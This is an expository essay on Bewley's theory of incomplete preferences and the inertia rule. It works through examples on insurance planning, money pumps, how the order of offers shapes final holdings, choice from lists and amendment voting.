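A person spends money in periods 0 and 2 and gets utility log(1 + x) from spending x in either period. Income arrives only in period 2 and is 3 in the low state or 5 in the high state. The probability q of the low state could be anything from 1/6 to 1/3. The person can borrow in period 0 without interest and must repay in period 2. In period 1, the person may be able to buy insurance that pays two units in the low state for every unit given up in the high state.

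Suppose the person ignores the insurance and chooses how much to borrow, x, by maximising expected utility at q = 1/3:

log(1 + x) + (1/3) log(4 − x) + (2/3) log(6 − x).

At the maximum, the benefit of spending slightly more now equals the expected cost of having slightly less later:

1/(1 + x) = (1/3)/(4 − x) + (2/3)/(6 − x).

The solution is x = 2, where both sides equal 1/3. The person spends 2 now and has 1 left in the low state or 3 in the high state. This plan is best under one of the priors, so no other plan that ignores insurance dominates it.

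Now suppose the insurance appears in period 1. An extra unit in the low state costs half a unit in the high state. A small extra amount is worth 1/2 per unit in the low state, where the person has 1, and 1/4 per unit in the high state, where the person has 3. The gain per unit of insurance is therefore

q/2 − (1 − q)/8,

which is +1/12 at q = 1/3 but −1/48 at q = 1/6. Larger purchases do worse per unit, because each further unit adds less utility in the low state and costs more in the high state. No amount of insurance is better than none under every prior, so the person refuses it.

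However, in period 0 the person could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy an equal amount of insurance if it appeared. The gains per unit from small changes to the original plan are as follows.

| Change | Gain at q = 1/6 | Gain at q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow more | +1/24 | 0 |
| Buy insurance | −1/48 | +1/12 |
| Do both | +1/48 | +1/12 |

If the insurance appears with probability α, the expected gain from the revised plan is 1/24 − α/48 at q = 1/6 and α/12 at q = 1/3. Both gains are positive however small α is, and because the gain is linear in q, it is also positive under every prior in between. Under the prior that makes low income least likely, the extra borrowing makes up for the loss on insurance. By period 1 the borrowing is fixed, and the insurance on its own no longer passes the test. Refusing the insurance then is consistent with inertia, but it was a mistake in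 period 0 to ignore the possibility that it would appear.

The result depends on which prior supports the original plan. Bewley notes that if the person had maximised at some lower q, planning to refuse the insurance could have been rational when α was small, but this holds only if q is low enough. At q = 1/4, the best amount to borrow without insurance is about 2.09. No other prior supports borrowing that amount, and the insurance is still worth buying under this one, so a plan to refuse it is again dominated. Below about q = 0.19, the insurance is not worth buying under the prior that supports the plan, and planning to refuse it is undominated whatever the value of α. Bewley decides against requiring agents to choose plans that are best under some prior in the interior of the set. Such a requirement could conflict with inertia, because the only undominated plan that beats the agent's starting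 point may be best under a prior near the edge.

### Acting without a complete plan

Bewley falls back on *bounded rationality*, the idea that sensible behaviour has to allow for the limits of human thought. Nobody can list every decision they might face in a lifetime, and he thinks powerful computers would not help, because people lack imagination rather than computing capacity. People who cannot plan completely will sometimes have good reason to change their minds, and inertia means doing so only when the change is an improvement.

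Bewley makes this more precise by imagining an agent that solves a simplified model of its situation at each stage and has a rule for turning any such model into a plan. When the model changes, the agent applies its existing rule. It keeps that rule if the plan is undominated in the new model, and otherwise adopts a rule whose plan dominates the old rule's plan. The rule could be a standard procedure, or even "maximise expected utility under this one prior". Bewley admits that a sensible person could plausibly behave this way and that the concept of rationality becomes ambiguous once limits of this kind are introduced.

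Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, explain more exactly when it is reasonable not to reconsider. Their example is Mary, who goes to work each morning without asking herself whether to resign. Deliberating takes effort, and a vague sense that little has changed may be reason enough not to do it. In their model, a person keeps the status quo as long as the theory that it is the best choice explains the accumulated evidence at least as well as any rival theory. One testable consequence is that if some new information leads a person to leave the status quo, more information of exactly the same kind cannot bring the person back.

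This supports only part of the loose version. It helps explain why Mary has no plan for a job offer she has never considered. Once she gets the offer, she has to consider it, and by Bewley's rule she refuses it unless it is better under all her priors. Gilboa and Wang's Mary keeps her job because the evidence favours the theory that it is best, whereas a Bewley agent may keep a job without thinking it better than the alternative.

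### The photograph experiment

Bewley proposed testing the theory by showing participants a photograph of someone whose age they did not know but the experimenter could verify. The experimenter would offer a series of lotteries whose payoffs depended on that person's age. Once a participant accepted a lottery, each new one would be offered as a replacement for the one they currently held. Participants would know that their choices did not affect the sequence. At the end, the experimenter would reveal the age and pay out the last lottery accepted. Some payoffs would have to be negative, so participants might also need to be paid a fixed fee. The stakes should be large enough to interest people but small enough for utility to be roughly linear in money.

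Under the loose version, each accepted lottery must be at least as valuable as the one before it under every prior in a fixed set. Suppose state 1 is that the person is over 50, and p is its probability. If a participant who holds A accepts B, the change is (−8, 8), which has a positive expected value only if p is below 0.5. If the participant then accepts A+ for B, the change is (9, −7), which requires p to be above 0.4375, and some priors satisfy both conditions. If the participant instead returns from B to A, p must be above 0.5. No prior satisfies both this and the first condition, so the participant's choices would contradict the theory.

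A participant with a single prior would also pass this test, and so would one who refused everything. Bewley does not assume here that people accept every lottery that is better under all their priors, so refusals can't contradict his theory. The design is therefore better at finding violations of the theory than at showing that preferences are incomplete.

Bewley found it hard to imagine how an experimenter could truly surprise participants, since they expect a sequence of offers. Under the surprise version, an accepted lottery therefore need not become the point of comparison for the next. Each lottery chosen would still have to be better than nothing under every prior, but it would not have to beat the one before. He expected behaviour to look largely as Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case theory predicts, with only irregular or indeterminate choices favouring his own theory. As an alternative,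 he suggested finding people whose circumstances already differed and offering them small, real insurance contracts, for example against losing their jobs. The experimenter would compare what people at risk would pay with what people not at risk would accept. He thought this too would be "fraught with ambiguities".

Participants could also learn something from the offers. In pilot sessions for their experiment on ambiguous gambles, Maltz and Romagnoli used a bag with unspecified contents, and many participants made inferences about the contents from the stakes on offer. A participant looking at the photograph could similarly guess at the age from the lotteries. Maltz and Romagnoli avoided this problem in their final design by using a stock index, but they kept the endowed gamble fixed, so the experiment did not test whether an accepted option becomes the new status quo.

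Nobody seems to have run the photograph experiment and published the results. The closest work is Sautua's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification* (2016), in which 100 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, received successive offers. In one group, 49 people picked a colour and one of two bags before learning what they were for. They then learned that they would win $10 if a ball from their bag matched their colour. After filling in two unrelated forms, they were offered an extra 10 cents to switch to the other bag, an offer they had no particular reason to expect. Another 51 people had a similar choice between two dice with a known 50 per cent chance of winning. In the bag group, 61 per cent refused to switch, compared with 47 per cent in the dice group, but the difference is only suggestive (one-tailed p = 0.078).

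Sautua interprets the difference as support for Bewley's theory, but this depends on how participants understood the bags. An assistant set the number of red balls in each bag by drawing from slips numbered 0 to 10, in front of the participants but without telling them the result. Anyone who thought through the procedure would conclude that either colour had a 50 per cent chance. Sautua uses this fact to derive the predictions of several rival theories. If it is applied to Bewley's theory too, the agent knows the odds and should take the 10 cents.

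The next offer was to split the gamble by drawing a ball from each bag and receiving $5 for each match. Of the 30 people who had refused to switch bags, 20 accepted. With linear utility, Bewley's theory predicts that all 30 would refuse. Splitting changes the expected payoff by half as much as switching would and comes with no bonus, so under any prior where switching lowers the expected payoff, splitting lowers it too. Thirteen of the 24 people who had refused to switch dice also chose to split, which suggests that many participants wanted to spread their risk even when they knew the odds.

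Participants could then revise their choices. In the group with bags, they said what they would do after each possible result of one practice draw from each bag, and 24 of the 34 who had chosen to split kept to it in every case. In the group with dice, participants faced changed odds of winning, and only 10 of the 29 who had chosen to split always kept to it. If an accepted option became the new status quo, one would expect the persistence seen in the group with bags. This is weak evidence, though, because a single practice draw gives much less information about a bag than an announced change in the odds gives about a die.

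How people acquire the status quo also seems to matter. In a companion experiment on regret and indecision, reported in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making*, Sautua (2017) assigned the starting gamble at random. Refusals were lower, at 49 per cent with unknown contents and 31 per cent with known odds. Roca and colleagues had found the same attachment to gambles that people picked themselves.

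### When offers keep coming

Moving the status quo with every accepted trade makes most sense when the agent does not foresee the offers. An agent may plausibly fail to foresee one offer, or a few. Bewley defended surprise by arguing that a false assumption is irrational only if there is good reason to doubt it, but a run of offers is such a reason. An agent that has received ten offers and still gives no probability to an eleventh is ignoring its own experience.

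If the agent does expect more offers, it can compare whole plans, and an undominated plan may include a swap that the inertia rule would refuse. An agent that still compares each offer with its latest acquisition needs some reason not to plan, such as the difficulty of listing possible future offers. As the insurance example shows, an agent that considers each offer only when it arrives can end up with a plan that it would have rejected under every one of its priors if it had looked ahead.

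## Why accepted trades cannot add up to a certain loss

An agent that moves its point of comparison with every accepted trade may plan badly, but no series of trades it accepts can add up to a certain loss. The usual objection to incomplete preferences, as Bewley summarises it, is that haphazard choices among incomparable options can be intransitive and so expose the agent to a money pump. Inertia prevents this by removing the haphazard choices. The original money pump relied instead on a cycle of preferences.

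### The dean and the three contracts

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells it. A university offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. But he prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes he is back at the full professorship and has paid $60, and the dean can repeat the offers.

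The fees only have to be small. Anyone who strictly prefers one contract to another should still prefer it after a small enough deduction.

A candidate who knew the dean's offers in advance could protect himself. He would see that taking the associate professorship leads back to the full professorship minus the fees. If he liked that less than the assistant professorship, he would change contracts once and stop. Gustafsson counts a money pump as evidence of irrationality only if the victim knows the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more need not be irrational. He constructs other pumps that work on people with cyclic preferences even if they look ahead.

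Unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle. Under any given prior, each step would have to raise expected utility, but a cycle returns to the same option and therefore to the same expected utility.

### Why the inertia rule is safe

Let X₀ be the agent's starting holding and X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ its holdings after each accepted trade, with any fees already deducted. Under the inertia rule, every accepted trade satisfies

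E_π(Xₖ) > E_π(Xₖ₋₁) for every π in Π.

If the set of priors Π stays the same throughout, these inequalities join up:

E_π(Xₙ) > E_π(Xₙ₋₁) > … > E_π(X₀) for every π in Π.

The agent therefore prefers its last holding to every earlier one, so it can never return to an earlier holding, with or without a fee. A certain loss is also impossible. The last holding must pay more than the first holding, X₀, in at least one state, because otherwise it could not have a higher expected utility than X₀ under any prior.

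Bewley's diagram for two states plots the payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and the payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. The options that the agent prefers to its holding lie above two lines through the holding, one for each end of the interval of priors. If p, the probability of state 1, is between 0.4 and 0.6, the lines have slopes of −2/3 and −3/2. Accepting an offer moves the agent to a point inside the wedge above both lines, and the wedge that starts at the new point lies inside the old one. The old holding is outside the new wedge, so no later trade can reach it.

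The number of offers, their order and the number of traders make no difference, as long as trading eventually stops. If it never stopped, the agent might keep improving its holding without ever receiving a payoff.

The agent can still lose from a trade it accepts. If it swaps S = (10, 10) for A = (16, 8) and state 2 occurs, it gets 8 instead of 10. It can also lose on average if the true probability of state 1 lies outside its set. At p = 0.2, A is worth 9.6 on average, so a trader who knew the odds could expect to gain 0.4 from the swap, but would not be certain to gain.

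The agent may also miss gains by refusing two bets that together guarantee a profit, or a trade that would have led to better offers. The proof requires only that every trade the agent accepts be a unanimous improvement, so an agent that refused every offer would be equally safe from a certain loss. Immunity to money pumps is therefore only part of the case for the inertia rule.

### How the permissive rule fails

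An agent with transitive preferences can still suffer a certain loss if it accepts trades those preferences do not support. An agent following the permissive rule can have the same priors and transitive preferences as one following the inertia rule, and differ only in accepting any offer that is not unanimously worse than what it holds. The table shows the expected gain from each of four successive offers, starting from A.

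| Holding | Offer | Gain at p = 0.4 | Gain at p = 0.6 | Permissive rule | Inertia rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 8) | (8, 16) | +1.6 | −1.6 | Accept | Refuse |
| (8, 16) | (15, 7) | −2.6 | +0.6 | Accept | Refuse |
| (15, 7) | (7, 15) | +1.6 | −1.6 | Accept | Refuse |
| (7, 15) | (14, 6) | −2.6 | +0.6 | Accept | Refuse |

The permissive agent trades A for B = (8, 16) and then B for A- = (15, 7), losing one unit in each state. After four trades it has lost two units in each state, and the trader can continue indefinitely by taking one more unit off both options each time. An agent that follows the inertia rule refuses the first offer and keeps A.

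The move from A to B keeps expected utility from falling only if p is at most 0.5, and the move from B to A- only if p is at least 0.5625, so no single prior meets both conditions. The permissive agent can justify the first trade with one prior and the second with another, although the two trades together lower expected utility under every prior in its set.

Gustafsson treats the sequence from A to B to A- as a pump in its own right, but a weak one if the agent merely lacks a preference at each step. Such an agent might take B and then keep it, leaving the trader without a profit. The permissive rule removes this uncertainty because it makes the agent accept both offers.

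An agent can lose money even if it accepts only some trades between incomparable options. Eric Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that this can happen over a chain of decisions when the agent systematically chooses between such options at random. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at each offer. It has a one in four chance of going straight from A to B to A-, but a trader who repeats each refused offer will eventually get it there, after four offers on average. Tossing a coin between options of equal value does not cause this loss. For example, an agent with the single prior p = 0.5 is indifferent between A and B, so it could toss a coin between them, but it would then refuse to exchange B for A-.

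Danan's remedy is to choose deliberately among incomparable options. The inertia rule does this by always keeping the current holding. An agent that ranked all options by one fixed prior from its set would also avoid a certain loss, since its expected utility under that prior would never fall.

Gustafsson argues that an agent that trades A for B and then B for A- makes its mistake in the first trade. By the second trade, A is no longer available, and the agent does not prefer B to A-. If it knew from the start that the second offer was coming, it should have kept A, because accepting B could lead to something worse than A but nothing better. The inertia rule also requires keeping A. If the second offer comes as a surprise, the agent has no such reason to keep A, and only a rule about incomparable options would have stopped it from accepting B.

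The agent could instead remember that it once held A and refuse A- because it is worse than A. Gustafsson objects that A is then a sunk cost, and that only the options still available should guide a choice. Whether or not that objection succeeds, an agent that has followed the inertia rule from the start does not need to remember its past holdings, because its current holding is better than all of them.

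### What a trader can charge

The proof also limits how much traders can earn from the agent. Suppose it starts with S, pays fees that add up to F units of utility in every state, and ends with X. What it has left, X minus F, must be better than S under every prior, so

F < min E_π(X − S).

The limit is the same as for a direct swap from S to X, so a trader cannot earn more by leading the agent through intermediate options. The limits for p between 0.4 and 0.6 are as follows.

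| Final holding before fees | Expected gain over S | Least favourable prior | Total fees must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ = (17, 9) | 8p − 1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| A = (16, 8) | 8p − 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| B = (8, 16) | 6 − 8p | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A- = (15, 7) | 8p − 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The trader can get close to the limit of 2.2 for A+ by offering it directly or by offering A first. If the trader offers A first, the agent will pay any amount under 1.2 to move from S to A, then any amount under 1 to move from A to A+, because A+ pays one more unit than A in each state.

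The trader earns less by going through B. The agent will again pay anything under 1.2 for the first move, but A+ is worth 0.6 less than B at p = 0.4, so the trader must pay the agent more than 0.6 to make the second move. The trader's total is therefore less than 0.6. Because the least favourable prior can differ between moves, as it does here (p = 0.6 for the move to B and p = 0.4 for the move to A+), a detour can lower the trader's total but never raise it.

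If the agent ends with S again, the expected gain before fees is zero, so F must be negative, meaning that the trader pays the agent on net. With the earlier limits of 1.2 for moving from S to A and 2.8 for moving back, the trader would lose more than 1.6 on the round trip.

For a permissive agent, these figures are reversed. It will pay up to 2.8 to swap S for A, because A is worth that much more than S at p = 0.6. It will then accept as little as 1.2 to swap back, because A is worth only that much more at p = 0.4. It loses 1.6 on the round trip, and a trader can repeat the trades to collect that amount each time. The same gap between buying and selling prices protects an agent that follows the inertia rule.

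### Whether money pumps show that preferences must be transitive

Philosophers have also tried to argue in the other direction, that rational preferences must be transitive because intransitive ones expose an agent to money pumps. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump does not establish this, because it applies only to cycles of strict preference. Someone might be indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, yet prefer a to c. These preferences are intransitive but contain no cycle of the kind the dean exploited.

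Gustafsson proposed a way around this in 2010. He considers three bets whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs.

| Bet | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | a | b | c |
| L2 | b | c | a |
| L3 | c | a | b |

L2's prize is as good as L1's in the first two events and better in the third, so the person should prefer L2 to L1. By the same reasoning, they should prefer L3 to L2 and L1 to L3. These strict preferences form a cycle, so a trader can money-pump the person by offering the bets instead of the original options.

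Mongin objects that the person might give one of the events zero probability, which would break the cycle, and that preferences among the prizes might vary with the event. He illustrates the second objection with a climber who has to choose between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso without knowing how fit he will be in a year. If he is in excellent shape, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is in mediocre shape, he will find them equally horrendous. He will prefer the highest mountain to the lowest only if his fitness is fair. When there is only one strict preference, in only one of the three events, no arrangement of bets produces a cycle. Mongin concludes that the extended argument is valid but restricted in scope.

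The argument has another problem if preferences can be incomplete. Comparing L1 with L2 requires b to be at least as good as a, which is true if the person is indifferent between them but false if they are incomparable.

Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. He discusses someone who is comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and does not want to judge either at least as preferred as the other. This person's preferences might be incomplete, or they might be complete but indeterminate, so that some ranking of the two careers holds but it is not determinate which. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument works if rationality requires complete preferences but allows indeterminate ones.

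Suppose an agent follows the inertia rule and prefers X to Y and Y to Z but cannot rank X and Z, so its preferences are not transitive. A trader can move it from Z to Y and from Y to X, charging a little each time. To start again, the trader would have to move it from X back to Z, and the agent refuses that trade under the inertia rule. If its preferences were complete and it did not prefer X to Z, it would find Z at least as good as X. It would then trade X for Z plus a small bonus, and the trader could recover the bonus on the other two trades if the agent's preferences for X over Y and Y over Z were strong enough.

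Under the inertia rule, the agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it already has. It can finish with something worse than it started with only if those preferences contain a cycle. A money pump can therefore show at most that such an agent should avoid cycles, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity. Bewley could not have used money pumps to justify his transitivity assumption, and he does not try to. He keeps the assumption because he thinks it has some normative justification.

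In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys his Never Worse Principle. Under this principle, if one option never does worse than another, you should not disprefer the first.

Bewley's preferences avoid this conflict if "X never does worse than Y" means that X yields at least as much utility as Y in every state. No prior then gives Y a higher expected utility, so the agent never prefers Y to X. Its preferences are still transitive. The conflict must therefore involve outcomes that the agent cannot rank even when it knows which state has occurred, as might be true of the two careers.

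Doody also holds that incomplete preferences already make an agent vulnerable to money pumps, although he considers the money-pump argument for transitivity more serious than the one for completeness. The permissive agent is vulnerable, but an agent with the same preferences that follows the inertia rule is not.

Handfield (2013) uses a similar policy to defend transitivity in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argued that "better than" is not transitive, so A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Handfield thinks this view very likely leads to scepticism about practical reason. He suggests that rational agents might instead regard some options as incommensurate in value and keep the status quo to avoid suboptimal choices among them.

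In his 2022 book, Gustafsson, by contrast, denies that rational preferences can be incomplete. He argues for completeness using a sequence in which later offers depend on earlier choices, and then uses completeness as a premise in his argument for transitivity. Anyone who rejects his case for completeness therefore has no reason to accept that argument either.

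## How the order of offers decides the final holding

Under the inertia rule, an agent never ends up with something worse than it started with. But it may be offered several improvements, and accepting one can lead it to refuse the others. In the five-option example, suppose the agent starts with S = (10, 10) and a trader makes three swap offers, for A = (16, 8), B = (8, 16) and A+ = (17, 9). The agent's priors again put p, the probability of state 1, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The table shows the results of making these offers in two different orders.

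| Order | Offer | Current holding | Lowest expected gain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A+ | A | S | +1.2 | Accept |
| | B | A | −1.6 | Refuse |
| | A+ | A | +1.0 | Accept |
| B, A, A+ | B | S | +1.2 | Accept |
| | A | B | −1.6 | Refuse |
| | A+ | B | −0.6 | Refuse |

The agent ends with A+ in the first order and with B in the second, although the priors, starting point and offers are the same. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with B end at B, and the other four end at A+. Repeating the offers changes nothing, because an agent with A+ refuses A and B, and an agent with B refuses A and A+.

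Two agents with these priors, one holding A+ and the other B, would also refuse to swap with each other. Since their priors are the same, they wouldn't agree on a side bet either. Bewley describes the same situation for a continuous range of options, where two people with identical preferences might choose different points along the frontier and neither would then want to move. He contrasts them with two Gilboa–Schmeidler agents, who would choose the same point. In the example, the worst expected values are 11.2 for both A and B and 12.2 for A+, so a Gilboa–Schmeidler agent ends with A+ whatever the order of offers.

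### Which final holdings are possible

The example illustrates a general result. Take any finite menu of options, and suppose a trader offers each one once, as a swap for whatever the agent holds at the time. If the agent follows the inertia rule with a fixed set of priors, then:

1. The final holding is undominated among the starting holding and the options on the menu.
2. If anything on the menu beats the starting holding, the possible final holdings are exactly the undominated options that beat it. Otherwise the agent keeps what it started with.
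3. The order therefore matters if and only if at least two undominated options beat the starting holding.

To prove the first part, call the final holding F. The proof against money pumps shows that F is at least as good as anything the agent held earlier, including its starting holding. Now suppose some option Y on the menu beats F. By transitivity, Y also beats whatever the agent held when the trader offered Y, so the agent accepted Y. But then F is either Y or better than Y, which contradicts the assumption that Y beats F.

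For the second part, suppose something beats the starting holding. F is undominated, so it cannot be the starting holding and must be an undominated option that beats the starting holding. Conversely, the trader can make any such option the final holding by offering it first. The agent accepts it and refuses every later offer, because nothing beats what it has. At least one such option exists, because preferences cannot cycle and the menu is finite. The third part follows immediately.

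Accepting an offer can only shrink the set of options the agent can trade for later, because anything that beats the new holding also beat the old one. Starting with a better holding can also shrink this set. A- = (15, 7) beats S under every prior, but B does not beat A-, so an agent that starts with A- always ends with A+, while an agent that starts with S might end with A+ or B.

An agent with one prior ends with the option of highest expected utility, whatever the order of offers. In the example, this is B if p is below 7/16 and A+ if p is above it. At 7/16, both are worth 12.5 and the agent keeps whichever came first. Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), in *Choice by sequential procedures*, prove a related result about a person who compares options two at a time and discards the loser of each pair, following a fixed order of pairs called a route. The person's choices from all menus maximise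 a single strict ranking if and only if they are consistent with every possible route.

More uncertainty does not always make the order matter more. In the next table, the menu is still A, B and A+, but the interval of priors around 0.5 gets wider.

| Priors for p | Options that beat S | Possible final holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | A, B, A+ | A+ |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | A, B, A+ | A+ |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | A, B, A+ | A+ or B |
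| 0.2 to 0.8 | A+ | A+ |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | None | S |

A+ beats B when the interval is narrow, and B no longer beats S when the interval is wide, because B is worth only 9.6 at p = 0.8. As the interval widens, the order of offers starts to matter when the lower end falls to 0.4375 and stops mattering when the upper end reaches 0.75. Within this range, the agent is too unsure to rank A+ and B but still sure enough to give up S for one of them.

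The agent can even end with something that is not the best option under any of its priors. Suppose the menu also includes D = (12.3, 12.3). A+ is worth 0.1 less than D at p = 0.4, and B is worth 1.1 less at p = 0.6, so neither is better than D under every prior. If the trader offers D first, the agent accepts and keeps it. But B is worth more than D whenever p is below 0.4625, and A+ is worth more whenever p is above 0.4125, so under every prior at least one of them is better than D. An agent with a single prior would never finish with D, whatever the order of offers.

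A fair coin toss between A+ and B has an expected utility of 12.5 in both states, so it dominates D. Bewley counts a plan as undominated only if no other plan, including one that randomises, beats it. An agent that foresaw all four offers would therefore not plan to end with D, but one that is offered D unexpectedly can compare it only with S.

### Preferences that are acyclic but not transitive

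The proof requires transitivity, not just the absence of cycles. Suppose a cautious agent prefers X to Y only if X is better under every prior and pays at most 2 units less than Y in any state. These preferences cannot form a cycle, because unanimous preferences cannot. But they are not transitive, because two trades that each lose 2 units in the same state lose 4 together, which exceeds the agent's limit.

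Let C = (22, 6). The agent prefers A to S and C to A, since each of these trades lowers the payoff by 2 units in state 2, raises it by 6 in state 1 and has an expected gain of at least 1.2. It does not prefer C to S, because C yields 4 units less in state 2. If the trader offers A and then C, the agent accepts both and ends with C. If the trader offers C and then A, the agent refuses C and accepts A, so it ends with A even though it prefers C to A.

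A second round of offers would correct this, because the agent would then trade A for C. An agent with acyclic preferences never returns to an earlier holding, so it eventually reaches an undominated option if the menu is finite and the rounds continue. With transitive preferences, one round is always enough. The difference matters for models of status-quo bias that do not assume transitivity, such as Gerasimou's, which requires only acyclic preferences.

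### Choice from lists

Economists have studied this kind of process as choice from a list. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) considers people who see options in sequence, such as a job-seeker who receives one offer after another. In one example, called successive choice, the person stores the first option in a "register" and replaces it whenever a later option "rejects" it. An agent that follows the inertia rule chooses this way, with S as the first option in the register and one option rejecting another whenever it is unanimously preferred.

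The main condition is *partition independence*. It requires that choosing from a whole list give the same result as cutting the list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners in the order in which they appeared. The inertia agent violates this condition. From the list S, A, B, A+ it chooses A+, because it already holds A when it meets B, so it refuses B and then accepts A+. If we cut the list in the middle, the agent chooses A from the first part (S, A). In the second part (B, A+) it starts with B and refuses A+. Choosing between A and B in that order, it keeps A, so it ends with A instead of A+.

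Rubinstein and Salant prove that partition independence is equivalent to the condition that removing an unchosen option never changes the choice. The example violates this condition too. Without A, the list is S, B, A+, and the agent ends with B.

Partition independence allows order to matter only for breaking ties, but order does more than that for the inertia agent. Rubinstein and Salant show that partition independence holds exactly when the person has a complete ranking and breaks ties by position, always taking the first or always the last option within a given group of equally good ones. An agent with one prior that trades only for a strict improvement fits this description, since it takes the first of the best options. So does Herbert Simon's "satisficer", who takes the first option that is good enough, or the last option if none is.

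The same difference appears when an observer knows the menu but not the order. Rubinstein and Salant consider randomly generated lists and show that partition independence holds exactly when removing an option never lowers another option's chance of selection. With A, B and A+ in random order, the inertia agent ends with A+ two times in three. Without A, the chance falls to one in two. Although the agent never ends with A, including it makes A+ more likely because an agent holding A refuses B but accepts A+.

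A person with complete preferences could produce some of the same behaviour by adding a bonus to the utility of whatever they currently hold, as Rubinstein and Salant suggest in a version of successive choice. If S, A, B and A+ have utilities of 10, 12, 12 and 13, and the bonus is 0.5 for holding A and 1.5 for holding B, the person responds to offers of A, B and A+ just as the inertia agent does, in every order.

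One more option is enough to tell the two apart. Let B+ = (9, 17), which pays one unit more than B in each state. The inertia agent trades A for A+ and B for B+, but it refuses to trade A for B+ or B for A+. For the bonus model to match these responses, the following chain would have to hold, where u is utility and s is the bonus:

u(A+) > u(A) + s(A) ≥ u(B+) > u(B) + s(B) ≥ u(A+).

That would make the utility of A+ greater than itself, so no choice of utilities and bonuses works. An experimenter could use these four swaps to test for incomplete preferences, but would need to know the participants' priors at least roughly.

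Güney's *A theory of iterative choice in lists* (2014) also models a person who compares the current "survivor" with the next option in the list. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Daisuke Nakajima's related *Choice by iterative search* (2013) models people who search for options instead of receiving them in a list.

Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, assumes that a person compares the options in every menu in the same order, which an observer cannot see, and carries the winner of each comparison forward to the next. If x comes before y in that order, the person chooses x from a menu that includes y exactly when they would choose x from the same menu without y and would choose x from the pair x and y. An observer who finds an exception can infer that x comes after y. Yildiz proves that choices fit this procedure if and only if these inferences never form a cycle.

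An inertia agent with the hidden order A, B, A+ starts out holding the first available option. It chooses A from {A, B}, B from {B, A+}, and A+ from {A, A+}. These choices form a cycle, although its preferences are transitive. From all three options it chooses A+. Yildiz's method shows that A+ comes after both of the others, since the agent chooses A+ from the full menu even though it takes B over A+ when A is absent. The method does not show whether A or B comes first.

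An observer who also knows that the agent has transitive preferences and follows the inertia rule can work out the order of the offers and which pairs are incomparable. If B came before A, the choice of A over B would mean that the agent prefers A to B. Since it prefers A+ to A, it would also prefer A+ to B and would not keep B when offered A+. The order must therefore be A, B, A+. The agent's refusals then imply that it does not prefer B to A or A+ to B. It also cannot prefer A to B or be indifferent between them, because it would then prefer A+ to B. Similarly, it cannot prefer B to A+ or be indifferent between them, because it would then prefer B to A. A and B must therefore be incomparable, as must B and A+.

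*Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) contains the closest formal model to the inertia rule. In it, a decision maker goes through a list, compares each option with the current status quo, and keeps the status quo whenever the two are incomparable. Mu characterises which patterns of choice this procedure can produce and which preferences could explain a given pattern.

### What control of the order is worth

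A trader who has to make all three offers but can choose their order controls the outcome. If the trader believes that p = 0.6 and offers B first, the agent ends with B, which the trader values at 11.2. If the trader starts with A or A+, the agent ends with A+, which the trader values at 13.8. Choosing the order is therefore worth 2.6 to this trader. A trader who believes that p = 0.4 would rather give up A+, at 12.2, than B, at 12.8, so choosing the order is worth 0.6. For any p, it is worth |16p − 7|.

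The trader who steers the agent to B is not certain to gain from it. In state 1 the trader gives up 8 instead of 17, but in state 2 the trader gives up 16 instead of 9. The saving of 2.6 is an average over the two states, before fees. By the limits given earlier, the fee could be almost 2.2 for A+ and almost 1.2 for B. Even with the highest possible fees, the trader would do better by 1.6 on average with B.

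To steer the agent, the trader needs to know little about its priors, only that it prefers B to S and prefers nothing else on the menu to B. The agent cannot conclude that A+ would have been better, because under the prior p = 0.4 it would have been worse off by 0.6. But if the trader is right that p = 0.6, the agent loses on average what the trader saves.

### Voters in place of priors

Parliaments use a similar procedure called *amendment voting*, in which members vote between the first two proposals on an agenda, then between the winner and the third, and so on. *A foundation for strategic agenda voting* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Masatlioglu, 2014) lists the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland among the countries that use versions of it, normally with majority rule. An earlier version of Mu's paper, *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences*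 (2019), describes the same procedure in terms of candidates.

The procedure becomes the inertia rule when a voter replaces each prior and removing the current proposal requires a unanimous vote. The example needs only two voters, one for each end of the interval of priors. The voter with p = 0.4 ranks the options B, A+, A, S, and the voter with p = 0.6 ranks them A+, A, B, S. If both vote honestly on each pair, the committee ends with the same option as the agent for every order of offers.

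Voters who know the agenda may do better by voting strategically. Suppose the committee starts with S and will vote first on B and then on A+. The voter with p = 0.6 prefers B to S but blocks it to get A+, which both voters will then accept over S. An agent following the inertia rule accepts B and keeps it when offered A+.

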